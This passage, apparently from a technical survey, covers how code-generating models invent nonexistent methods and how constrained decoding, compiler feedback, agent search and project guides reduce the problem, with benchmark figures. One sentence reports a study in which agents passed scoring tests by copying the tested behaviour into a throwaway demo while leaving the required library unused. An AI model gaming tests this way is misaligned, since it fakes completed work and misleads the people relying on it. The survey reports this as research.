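Retrieval can add useful code to the prompt, but the Huawei tests showed that a model can still get a call wrong even when the prompt lists the valid ones. A program that can look up the names defined in a project can stop the model from writing one that doesn't exist. It can't determine which existing name is right, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which closed models seldom provide.

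### Striking out tokens

In *constrained decoding*, a checker removes tokens that can't lead to valid code before the software picks the next one from the model's probabilities. If the code so far ends in `TaxRules.` and `rateFor` is the only method in that class, the checker leaves only tokens such as `rate`, so the model can't write `getTaxRate`.

The checker does this with a *mask*, which gives each token $t$ a value $m(t)$ of 1 if it is allowed and 0 if not. The new probabilities are

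$$P'(t)=\frac{P(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_{u}P(u)\,m(u)}$$

The tokens that remain after masking keep the same probabilities relative to each other. If `get` was ten times as likely as `will` before the mask and both remain, it is still ten times as likely afterwards.

### MARIN's list of valid names

MARIN, the system that Chen and colleagues built after their tests at Huawei, applies such a mask to calls in Java projects. In the earlier example, the code ends in `reaction.` and the right call is `willReact()`. When the prompt included a similar snippet from the project containing `json.get("react")`, CodeLlama 7B wrote `getReact()`, a method the `Reaction` class doesn't have.

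MARIN begins by analysing the project's code without running it. It puts into the prompt the signatures from the current file and the files it imports, the code of functions that the unfinished method calls, and a list of the methods available at that point. In the example, the list has four names, and MARIN arranges them in a *prefix tree*, in which names that begin alike share a branch. Split into plausible tokens, the tree looks like this:

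```
reaction.
├── get ── Current ── Activity
├── set ─┬─ Current ── Activity
│        └─ Re ── act
└── will ── Re ── act
```

At the start, the mask allows only `get`, `set` and `will`, which rules out `isReacting`. If the model picks `will`, the mask allows only `Re`, and then only `act`. Once the name is complete, MARIN checks whether the method takes parameters. `willReact` takes none, so the model has to close the parentheses immediately. For a method with parameters, the model has to put something between the parentheses, but MARIN doesn't check the number or types of the arguments, so it would accept `TaxRules.rateFor(order.region())`, which is missing the date.

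The mask alone would probably not have fixed this example. `getCurrentActivity` is on the list, so the mask still allows `get`. A model that still preferred `get` would have written `getCurrentActivity()`, which exists but does the wrong job. With MARIN's prompt, CodeLlama gave `will` a probability of about 99%. Since a mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of `get` and `will`, the switch to `will` must have come from the added project code.

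Chen and colleagues tested MARIN with the same six open models on 416 calls from their 98 public Java projects, and with two of Huawei's own models on 109 calls from the company's internal projects. The table shows averages over the models. "Invented" again covers almost any call that differs from the developer's.

| Test set | Measure | Unfinished method only | With similar code | MARIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
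| Public, first half of method (221) | Invented | 69.7% | 55.9% | 17.3% |
| | Exact match | 25.4% | 38.5% | 76.2% |
| Public, second half of method (195) | Invented | 66.7% | 54.5% | 12.0% |
| | Exact match | 25.4% | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| Huawei (109) | Invented | 85.0% | 60.5% | 24.5% |
| | Exact match | 13.6% | 34.5% | 59.5% |

The paper's main result is that MARIN reduced invented calls on the public projects by an average of 73.56% compared with retrieval of similar code, which is close to the figure calculated from the individual scores. The 67.31% figure elsewhere in the paper covers only the first-half calls. At Huawei, the reduction was 59%.

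Most of this gain came from the prompt. Turning off the mask while keeping MARIN's prompt raised the share of invented calls by 11.5 points for first-half calls and 12.2 points for second-half calls. So better context accounts for about 27 of the 39 points by which MARIN beat retrieval on first-half calls. With the mask but no project code in the prompt, the share fell by only 16 points, to about 54%. The mask allows only names from MARIN's list, so the remaining errors must mostly be real methods that the developer didn't choose.

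MARIN would also be fast enough for completion while a developer types. It added about 0.02 seconds per call on the public projects and 0.03 at Huawei, while retrieval added roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds on the public projects.

The test was easier than writing a whole method because the model only had to supply one call, at a marked position, with the object before the dot already in place. A model that writes `totalFor` from scratch also has to choose `TaxRules`, and if it starts with `TaxService` instead, a mask on method names can't correct that mistake.

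### Using the editor's own list

Code editors already list the valid names when a developer types a dot. The list comes from a *language server*, a background program that analyses the project and responds to the editor's requests in a standard format. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) counts 302 such servers and proposes them as a natural source of project information for models.

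Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues had made this connection three years earlier in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (2023). In their method, *monitor-guided decoding*, a small program monitors the model's output. When the code ends in an object and a dot, the program queries the language server for the names that are valid there and masks all others. After each token it drops the names that no longer fit, and once the name is complete, the model writes without restrictions until the next dot. If the server returns no names, the program abandons the attempt.

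They tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects. Each model had to complete a method from a given dot onwards, and the scores below are for the best of six tries. "Names matched" measures how far the names in the generated code match the developer's before the first difference.

| Model and prompt | Compiles | Compiles, masked | Names matched | Names matched, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
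| SantaCoder, code before the dot | 60.0% | 73.0% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| SantaCoder, with selected project code | 66.4% | 78.1% | 42.4% | 44.5% |
| SantaCoder, code on both sides of the gap | 68.2% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 44.5% |
| text-davinci-003, code before the dot | 62.7% | 74.3% | 45.0% | 47.3% |

For SantaCoder, which has only 1.1 billion weights, the mask raised the compile rate by 13 points, while added project code raised it by 6. Project code did more than the mask to make the methods resemble the developer's version. The two work best together, as in MARIN. Agrawal and colleagues ran no tests, so nobody knows how many of the additional methods that compiled were also correct.

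The mask helped most with long, project-specific names. A common name may be a single token, but a name like `newServerNode` takes several, and the model can get any of them wrong. For the names that break into the most tokens, masking raised the share of next names the model predicted correctly by 22% to 28% in relative terms.

### Checking types as well as names

A call can name a real method and still fail to compile because an argument has the wrong type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that type errors made up 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from open models, and syntax errors only 6%.

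Their checker tracks the type of every variable and expression as the model writes. In one example, the code so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is already a number. Since `parseInt` needs text, CodeLlama 34B's continuation `, 10` would not compile. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to write that instead. It also blocks undeclared variables, so it could in principle reject `TaxService` before the model writes the dot after it.

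On two benchmarks of short, standalone functions, the checker more than halved compilation errors, but the share of functions that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms. *AGDecode* (2026) points out that the method covers a single property of code, and that checking meaning takes much longer than checking syntax.

### When the mask leads to the wrong answer

The mask checks one token at a time, so it can let the model start a name that has only bad valid completions. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example in Python. In version 2.0 of the PyTorch library, the function that computes the rank of a matrix is `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`, but a model gave its old name, `torch.matrix_rank`, a probability of 57% and the new one 19%. The mask let the model write `matrix`, because `torch.matrix_power` exists. It then blocked `rank`, which left `power` as the most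 likely continuation. This raised the probability of `torch.matrix_power`, which doesn't compute the rank, from 0.2% to 58%.

AdapTrack lets the model go back and replace tokens it has already written. When `matrix_` turns out to lead mostly to blocked names, the system recalculates the probability of the first token, `matrix`, which falls from 60% to under 1%. It then usually discards that token and tries another branch. In a test on 1,000 real Python files that call older TensorFlow functions, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B reproduced the developer's call in 21.7% of cases without a mask, 35.6% with an ordinary mask and 49.3% with AdapTrack.

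A checker that is too strict can also lower the share of tests that the code passes. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the TypeScript experiments with the same six models, running each ten times at several settings. Code written without the mask passed more tests in nearly every comparison. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the pass rate was 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. Some masked attempts ran out of time or tokens. Li and colleagues also used this checker and found that an ordinary mask helped some models and hurt others.

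Biagiola and colleagues traced much of the damage from the mask to the checker rejecting valid code. Without the mask, a small model wrote 4,231 answers that compiled, and the checker would have blocked 982 of them. One called a helper, `isPalindrome`, that was defined further down. With the mask on, the model wrote `is` and had to complete the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a palindrome helper that nothing called, and the resulting code compiled but was wrong.

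The same thing could happen to a developer who asks for `totalFor` before anyone has written `TaxRules`. The model could sensibly call `TaxRules.rateFor` and leave that method to be written later, but a strict mask would forbid the call and push the model towards some existing method. The TypeScript checker can't yet run on such a project, because it doesn't support imports or types that the project defines.

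A checker has less information in languages without declared types. In Java, the declaration of `reaction` shows which methods it has, but in Python a checker often has to infer them. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) switched Python language servers partway through because the first one missed too many references to serve as a standard. If a server like that supplied the mask, the model couldn't write valid names the server had missed.

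Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a mask built automatically from Python libraries' documentation on three small open models. On the Odex benchmark, invented features became slightly rarer for all three models, but two of them solved fewer problems. On the other two benchmarks, the mask sometimes made invented features more common. When one model had to draw a horizontal stem plot, the mask blocked a parameter that no longer exists, and the model filled in valid ones that didn't make the plot horizontal. Masking also added an average of 12 seconds per request, far more than MARIN's delay for a single call.

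### What tools do in 2026

Coding agents mostly check code after the model has written it. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) explains that constrained decoding needs the model's next-token probabilities and control over how the next token is chosen, so it can't be used with leading models that are available only as an online service. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues could still apply an approximate mask to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 because the service allowed limited masking. A company that sells a closed model could add a mask itself, but it would need a live analysis of each customer's project, and no company seems to have announced such a feature. Teams that run open-weight models on their own machines can use these methods now.

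Agents do use language servers, but to look things up. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with six tools that find and edit code by name through these servers. The model can look up `rateFor` before calling it, but it doesn't have to.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose a compromise that works with closed models. As the model writes, their system closes the open brackets in the unfinished code, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to the ordinary compiler for Rust, a language with strict rules. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the system stops the model and shows it the error message. Unlike a mask, this lets the model see what went wrong and rewrite earlier lines.

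They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on translating C programs into Rust and on writing small tools that need a recently changed library function. The figures are averages over both tasks.

| Compiler feedback | Code that fails to compile | Code that passes its tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After writing | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| During and after writing | 13.1% | 63.0% |

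Most of the improvement comes from feedback given after the code is written. Checking during writing helps less with invented names than with other errors, because a Rust file may define a function below the code that calls it. The system therefore has to allow an unknown name until the model can no longer define it, which may be at the end of the file. Of the quarter of errors it caught latest, 90.5% involved names, imports or methods that the compiler couldn't find.

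## What changes when an agent can search the project and run the code?

An agent can look up a name the model doesn't know, and a compiler can tell it when a guess was wrong. Direct generation offers neither kind of help, and most retrieval systems offer only the first. An agent might write `totalFor` like this:

1. It searches the project for `tax` and gets a list of matching lines, several of them in `TaxRules.java`.
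2. It opens that file and reads the signature of `rateFor`.
3. It writes the body of `totalFor` in `Invoice.java`.
4. It builds the project. If it forgot the date, the Java compiler stops with an error like this one:

```
Invoice.java: error: method rateFor in class TaxRules cannot be applied to given types;
  required: Region,LocalDate
  found:    Region
```

5. It adds `order.date()`, builds again and runs the tests.

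This loop deals with some of the errors described earlier much better than others.

| Error in `totalFor` | What would reveal it to the agent |
|---|---|
| Invented name | Opening `TaxRules.java`, or the compiler |
| Wrong parameters or types | Reading the signature, or the compiler |
| Misread return value | Reading the body of `rateFor`, or a test that checks an amount |
| Missed project rule | Reading the checkout code, or a test with an awkward amount |
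| Rewrite of existing code | Only a search that finds the helper |

In Python, tests also have to catch invented names, and a new method usually has no tests. The agent can write its own, but if it wrongly believes that `rateFor` returns 20 for a rate of 20%, it will probably use that value to calculate the amounts its tests expect.

### Whole files with and without an agent

Yang and colleagues compared agents with direct generation on 150 files from the PolyCodeEval projects, averaging about 900 lines each. They removed the function bodies from one file at a time and asked the model to write them all at once. In direct generation, the model had only the skeleton and the descriptions, as in the whole-file test described earlier. The agent could also read the rest of the project and use tools.

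| Set-up | Builds | Passes all tests | Tokens | Cost of 150 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 70.7% | 55.3% | 1.9 million | $13.35 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 88.0% | 76.7% | 23.6 million | $28.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 73.3% | 57.3% | 3.1 million | $16.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 74.0% | 56.7% | 63.3 million | $61.12 |

Codex cut GPT-5.4's failures from 67 files to 35, about the same proportional reduction as RepoCoder gave that model on single functions. Most of the gain again came from builds, with build failures falling from 44 files to 18, while files that built but failed a test fell from 23 to 17. Java improved most, from 14 to 24 correct files out of 29. In Python, one fewer file built with Codex, but correct files rose from 5 to 8 out of 13, so reading the project can also help a model get the behaviour right.

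Claude Code did no better than its model alone. Yang and colleagues found several causes in a sample of its failures. In 20 of the 150 tasks, it produced nothing testable because the run crashed or exceeded the ten-minute limit. Other runs ended normally but left some methods empty. In some finished files, the agent had confused parameter types, called methods that don't exist, or misread the structure of a returned value, even though it could have opened the relevant definitions.

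If the 20 missing results count as failed builds, then 19 of the files Claude Code finished failed to build, compared with 40 under direct generation. So the agent may have prevented many build errors but lost the benefit by not finishing 20 tasks. Those tasks were probably among the harder ones, though, which would make the finished files look better than they should. A longer time limit would have helped settle this.

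Codex used about 12 times as many tokens as direct generation but cost only about twice as much, probably because an agent resends much of the same text at every step and providers charge less for repeated text. The extra cost comes to about 48 cents for each additional correct file.

In the same paper, the agents wrote all 58 projects from scratch. Given only a specification and an empty folder, Claude Code got 22.4% of the projects fully right and Codex got 20.7%. With a skeleton of the original project, which fixed the files and signatures, they got 31.0% and 29.3%. But fewer of Claude Code's projects built successfully (62.1%, down from 74.1%). With the skeleton, an agent has to match existing names and types, which it doesn't have to do in an empty folder.

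### What running the code adds

An agent differs from direct generation in several ways at once, so the PolyCodeEval results can't show how much the build and test step contributes. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolated that step. The study used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, in which an agent has to change the project so that hidden tests pass. Three agents attempted each task under five sets of rules, from no test runs to unlimited ones, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the strictest setting, the agent could still search, read and edit, but the prompt forbade it to run tests and the project's libraries weren't installed.

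| Agent and model | Solved without running tests | Solved with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, and a few of these attempts worked. When the researchers blocked the test commands on 100 of the tasks, it solved 63, compared with 67 with unlimited test runs. None of the differences is statistically significant, but a benefit of a few points could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size. For Claude Code, working without test runs cut token use by more than half and time by about half.

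Claude Code and Codex edited at least one of the correct files more than 95% of the time without running anything, and they finished 54% to 66% of the tasks in a single edit. An agent that misunderstands a problem tends to check for the wrong thing. In 81% to 100% of the tasks that these two agents failed, their code passed their own checks but failed the official tests.

These results seem to conflict with the Rust experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, where giving models compiler messages after they wrote code more than doubled the share of code that passed its tests. But one of the Rust tasks depended on library functions that had recently changed, so the messages gave the models information they lacked. The Python projects in SWE-bench are well known, and the models have probably seen much of their code in training. For a Java method with an unfamiliar helper, where the compiler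 can detect an incorrect call, the build step should help more than Lin and colleagues measured, though they didn't test this case.

Too much test output can also hurt a small model. OpenCode did best when limited to one test run, solving 31 tasks instead of 20. With unlimited runs, test output filled much of its 65,000-token context window, and it more often submitted no change.

Agents can also pass tests without completing the task. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a library. When they could check their work against the scoring tests, they passed by copying the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

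### How much of the needed code agents find

Whether an agent solves a task doesn't show whether it read the right code. *ContextBench* (2026) measures the reading separately, on 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the real fix and traced the functions, classes and variables that someone would need to see to write it. They then gave GPT-5 only this code and let it try the task five times. If no attempt passed the tests, other developers annotated the task again. The selected code averages four files and about 460 lines per task.

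The benchmark logs the code the agent opens and requires it to list the code it considers essential before submitting a fix. *Recall* is the share of the annotated code that the agent's context covers, and *precision* is the share of the agent's context that is annotated code. The table compares five agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 harder tasks. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest, uses ordinary shell commands.

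| Agent | How it finds code | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Embedding search | 60.9% | 35.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special file commands | 72.6% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special file commands | 73.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
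| Prometheus | Graph of the project | 71.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

At best, the elaborate agents found slightly more of the right files than the simple agent, and they retrieved much more irrelevant code. The paper concludes that they may be over-engineered. That is fair for retrieval, but three of the four solved a few more tasks than the simple agent, including Prometheus, which solved 20 more out of 500.

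Changing the model made a larger difference. These are four models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved | Usage drop (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% | 0.43 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.44 |

The last column, the usage drop, measures how much of the code an agent opened was missing from its final context. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 had the largest drops and solved the fewest tasks. The usage drop is only an approximate measure of forgetting, because an agent could use a signature without listing it as essential. Still, it fits the earlier finding that agents reread their own functions and failed to call them.

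The models also searched differently. GPT-5 made about six searches per task and read about 120 lines each time, while Devstral 2 made 22 searches of about 12 lines each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 14 searches of about 30 lines each and solved the most tasks. It also reread the same code more than any other model did.

Agents sometimes never open a relevant file. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, took 287 situations from real projects, such as a failing test whose cause lies in another file, or a review comment that can't be answered from the reviewed file alone. The agents whose runs they logged opened none of the needed files in 27% to 35% of cases. When agents did find one, it was typically at the second or third step. Success therefore seldom depended on a long search, and an agent that starts in the wrong direction may just stop looking. The agents read about three files per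 case in one set-up and six in another.

According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), agents that use text search sometimes stop at the places where other code calls a helper function and never reach the function itself. As with RepoCoder, the agent can then copy the call without learning how the helper behaves.

A tool that lists callers and callees would lead the agent to the relevant code, but in a pilot with 20 tasks, agents mostly ignored such a tool and kept using text search. The paper instead puts this information in the code as short comments, where the agent's ordinary searches will find it.

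### Embeddings against text search

Coding agents mostly use text search, for which `grep` is the standard command, although embeddings usually beat text search in published comparisons. Xue, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain this in *Embeddings vs. Grep* (November 2026). They collected 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects. Some were SWE-bench problem reports, and the others were titles and descriptions that developers wrote for their own changes in 2022, 2023 and 2026. For each description, a search method ranked the project's files, and the right answers were the source files that the real change edited.

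The researchers used BM25 to represent text search and scored each ranking with *nDCG@10*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right files are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Source of the descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 on whole files | BM25 with names added by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Developers' own, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
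| Developers' own, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Developers' own, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

Part of the usual advantage of embeddings over BM25 comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Embedding models work better on short pieces of code, so researchers often split the files and run BM25 on the same pieces, even though BM25 does better on whole files. On the SWE-bench reports, running BM25 on whole files was enough by itself to shrink the embeddings' lead from 0.121 to 0.034. Embeddings also tend to rank test files highly, so their lead grows when a benchmark counts the edited tests as right answers.

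The rest of the embeddings' lead over BM25 comes mostly from descriptions that lack the code's words, which leave BM25 little to match. When Xue and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the rarest word each shared with the right file, the embeddings led by 0.125 in the quarter where that word was most common, and BM25 led by 0.046 in the quarter where it was rarest.

Wording can change the search results even when a description names the function. One developer's title for a change to the data library pandas was "DOC: DataFrame.reset_index names param can't be a tuple as docs state". The words `DOC` and `docs` made BM25 rank documentation files higher, and it put the right file eighth. The embedding search ranked that file first. After a language model rewrote the description to say what the code does, BM25 ranked the file first and the embedding search ranked it seventh.

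For the last column of the table, the search also included names that the code might contain, along with likely file names and error messages, all written by a language model from the description. RepoCoder does something similar with a wrong draft, as does an agent when it picks its own search terms. The added terms helped BM25 far more than the embeddings. BM25 then scored higher on all four sets, although only its lead on the SWE-bench reports is clearly more than chance. The model may have known these public projects from training, an advantage it wouldn't have with a private one.

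Combining the two rankings worked better than using embeddings alone, including on 539 descriptions from other projects that the researchers had set aside. They also tried about 30 ways to predict which method would do better on a given description. Only one looked promising in development, and it did no better on those 539 descriptions than always combining the rankings.

The choice of search tool made little difference to how often an agent edited the right files. Xue and colleagues gave the same model an ordinary command line, a BM25 index, an embedding index, or a tool that chose between methods, and tested each version on 96 tasks. The rates at which the four versions edited exactly the right files were within about four percentage points of each other. An agent can search again with other words when the first search fails, which probably makes up for a weaker tool. On 30 of the tasks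 they also tried different models, and the rate ranged from 3% to 30%. They didn't run tests on the edits, so these figures don't show whether the changes worked.

Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, report a large difference in the other direction. Their agents answered 65.2% of questions about a project correctly with embedding search and 46.2% with text search, which cost more than twice as much per correct answer. In the text-search set-up, however, the main agent handed the search to a helper agent, which returned only a condensed result. The condensing may have lost details that the answer needed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method.

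For smaller models, better search reduces the tokens used more than it increases the number of tasks solved. *CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agent averaged 23 rounds and 631,000 tokens per solved task, and much of that went on finding the file to change. *CodeGrep* then trained a separate 14-billion-weight model to do the searching and put the files it found into the agent's prompt. With these files, the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks instead of 25.8%, or six more, and used 19% fewer tokens on those it solved. With files from a plain BM25 search, it did slightly worse and used 21% more tokens. CodeGrep's suggestions were correct much more often than BM25's (68% precision against 38%), so suggested files seem to help only when most of them are correct. In a similar experiment, *CodeScout* (2026) reports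 a gain of 3.8% in solved tasks for an agent with a 4-billion-weight model.

### Written guides for agents

Over 60,000 open-source projects contain an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, according to a figure cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Makers of coding agents recommend these files, and many of their tools will write one on request.

The favourable evidence concerns speed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents worked more efficiently with the files, and suggests that a description of the project's structure reduces how much the agent has to explore. The study didn't assess whether the code was better.

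Gloaguen and colleagues tested project guides with four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first set of tasks was the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no guides, so each agent generated its own. The second was 138 new tasks that the researchers built from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written a guide. On the second set, they compared no guide, a generated guide and the developers' guide.

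Generated guides lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' guides raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the developers' guides and the generated ones was. Generated guides raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' guides raised it by up to 19%.

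The agents followed the guides. They used a package manager called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for the cost. Most of the guides contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't lead the agents to the right files any sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July 2026 with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. It used 17 tasks from three Python projects (15 for Claude Code). Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: with no guide, with the whole guide in its prompt, and with a set of topic files it could open as needed.

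| Guide | Claude Code solved | Codex solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 attempts | 30 of 51 attempts |
| Whole guide in the prompt | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Topic files on demand | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri estimates that reliably detecting an effect of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks, so the experiment rules out only large gains. Khatri's more useful finding is that in attempts that failed just a few tests, the agents usually knew enough about the project. In one, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the project's rule from reading the code but implemented the check incorrectly.

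The guide for a compiler called opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from a handful of tasks and could be due to chance, but such a warning takes little effort to write.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each tested agents from a single family, on tasks that happened to differ in how hard they were for those agents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested products from three companies.

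Neither experiment tested a guide containing a fact that the task requires and the agent can't easily discover. The billing team's rounding rule would be such a fact, unless the agent happened to read the checkout code. Khatri leaves open whether such guides would help, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting guides to such additional instructions. An agent that reliably follows an instruction to use `uv` would probably follow one about rounding.

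### What agents achieve in large projects

Agents can now make most ordinary changes to established Python projects without help. The ten SWE-bench projects that Xue and colleagues indexed have up to 2,752 Python files each. Codex with GPT-5.2 solved about 74% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks in the test-running experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53% of a harder set of tasks in eight languages. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 53% to 59% of their attempts at Khatri's tasks, but Khatri had added some of those tasks because Codex passed them only some of the time. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents of December 2026 probably have higher success rates.

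None of these experiments has separate scores for externally dependent methods, so they can't show whether the old gap has closed. The closest comparison is with the Java files in PolyCodeEval. In 2023, Copilot wrote one method at a time and got 8 of 52 externally dependent Java methods right. In 2026, Codex wrote every function body in a Java file at once, in files with at least three substantial functions, and got 24 of 29 files entirely right. The 2026 prompts described each function in more detail, and only tests were used to check the code, but completing a file is a much larger task than completing a method.

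## Do results on public projects hold for private code?

Nearly every task in the experiments so far, including the Java files that Codex completed, comes from open-source software. Models train on public code, so they may already know a public project's helpers. If the billing software were a popular project on GitHub, a model might write `TaxRules.rateFor(order.region(), order.date())` from memory, with only the signature of `totalFor` in its prompt. It couldn't do that for a private project. Tests on public code may therefore make direct generation look too good and understate what a model gains from seeing the project. Corso and colleagues guarded against this by using methods newer than the tools, but many later benchmarks don't.

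Some benchmarks have the opposite fault, because the leftover callers and tests described earlier make retrieval look too good.

### What models remember about public projects

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of a project and the text of a problem report, and asked which file needed fixing. The models saw no code or list of files. The largest set of reports came from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have checked. Its projects average 764 Python files per task.

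The table gives averages over the ten models, worked out from the paper's charts. The last column leaves out reports that mention a file path or an import.

| Source of the reports | Reports | Right file named | Right file named, no path in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer reports, same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
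| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |
| Eleven C# projects | 75 | 25% | 12% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both particular tasks and the twelve SWE-bench projects in general. The averages support the first claim better than the second, because newer reports from those projects were no easier than reports from NumPy or PyTorch. (The paper's text gives a higher range for the newer reports than its chart does, 50% to 68% instead of 43% to 59%, so this comparison is shaky.)

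For private code, the 37% is more relevant than the 67%. The models picked the right file more than a third of the time without access to the other popular projects, partly by guessing from naming habits, which would also work on a private project. They did much worse on the C# projects, which are about as large as the SWE-bench ones, but none of the five sets is private.

In another test, the models received only the lines just before the code that the real fix changed. They reproduced at least one changed block word for word in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some blocks may be short enough to guess, and the researchers had no newer tasks for comparison, so a match doesn't necessarily come from memory.

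### Does the memory raise scores?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who built MARIN) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by changing the names the agent saw in the projects. A program between the agent and the project replaced the project's own names for files, classes and functions, but left the names in Python and outside libraries unchanged. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would then become `Ledger` in other names too. When the agent ran a command, the program restored the original names, so the code and its tests worked as before.

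| Model | Solved, real names | Solved, new names | Extra steps | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% | 108% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% | 218% |

New names lowered each model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 7 points and greatly increased the work it did. Three other disguises (rewording the report, reordering the code and rewriting the code near the fix) had smaller effects. All four together lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization.

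Agents spent more than 80% of the extra steps finding and reading code. In one Django task, an agent searched for the familiar `get_..._display` pattern, found the faulty line almost at once, and finished in 37 steps. In the disguised project, it took 217 steps to submit the same fix.

Scores might have dropped because the new names are worse. `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database results, and any reader would find it harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the full disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the full disguise had reduced its successes by about a quarter, and the same reduction here would have been about five tasks. The result suggests that the disguise does little harm by itself, but 19 successes are too few to rule out a small effect.

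Even after renaming, a public project is more familiar to a model than a private one. The model may recognise Django's logic under other names, and the public libraries the code uses keep their names. Renaming may therefore remove only part of the advantage the model gets from memorisation.

### Leaks that flatter retrieval

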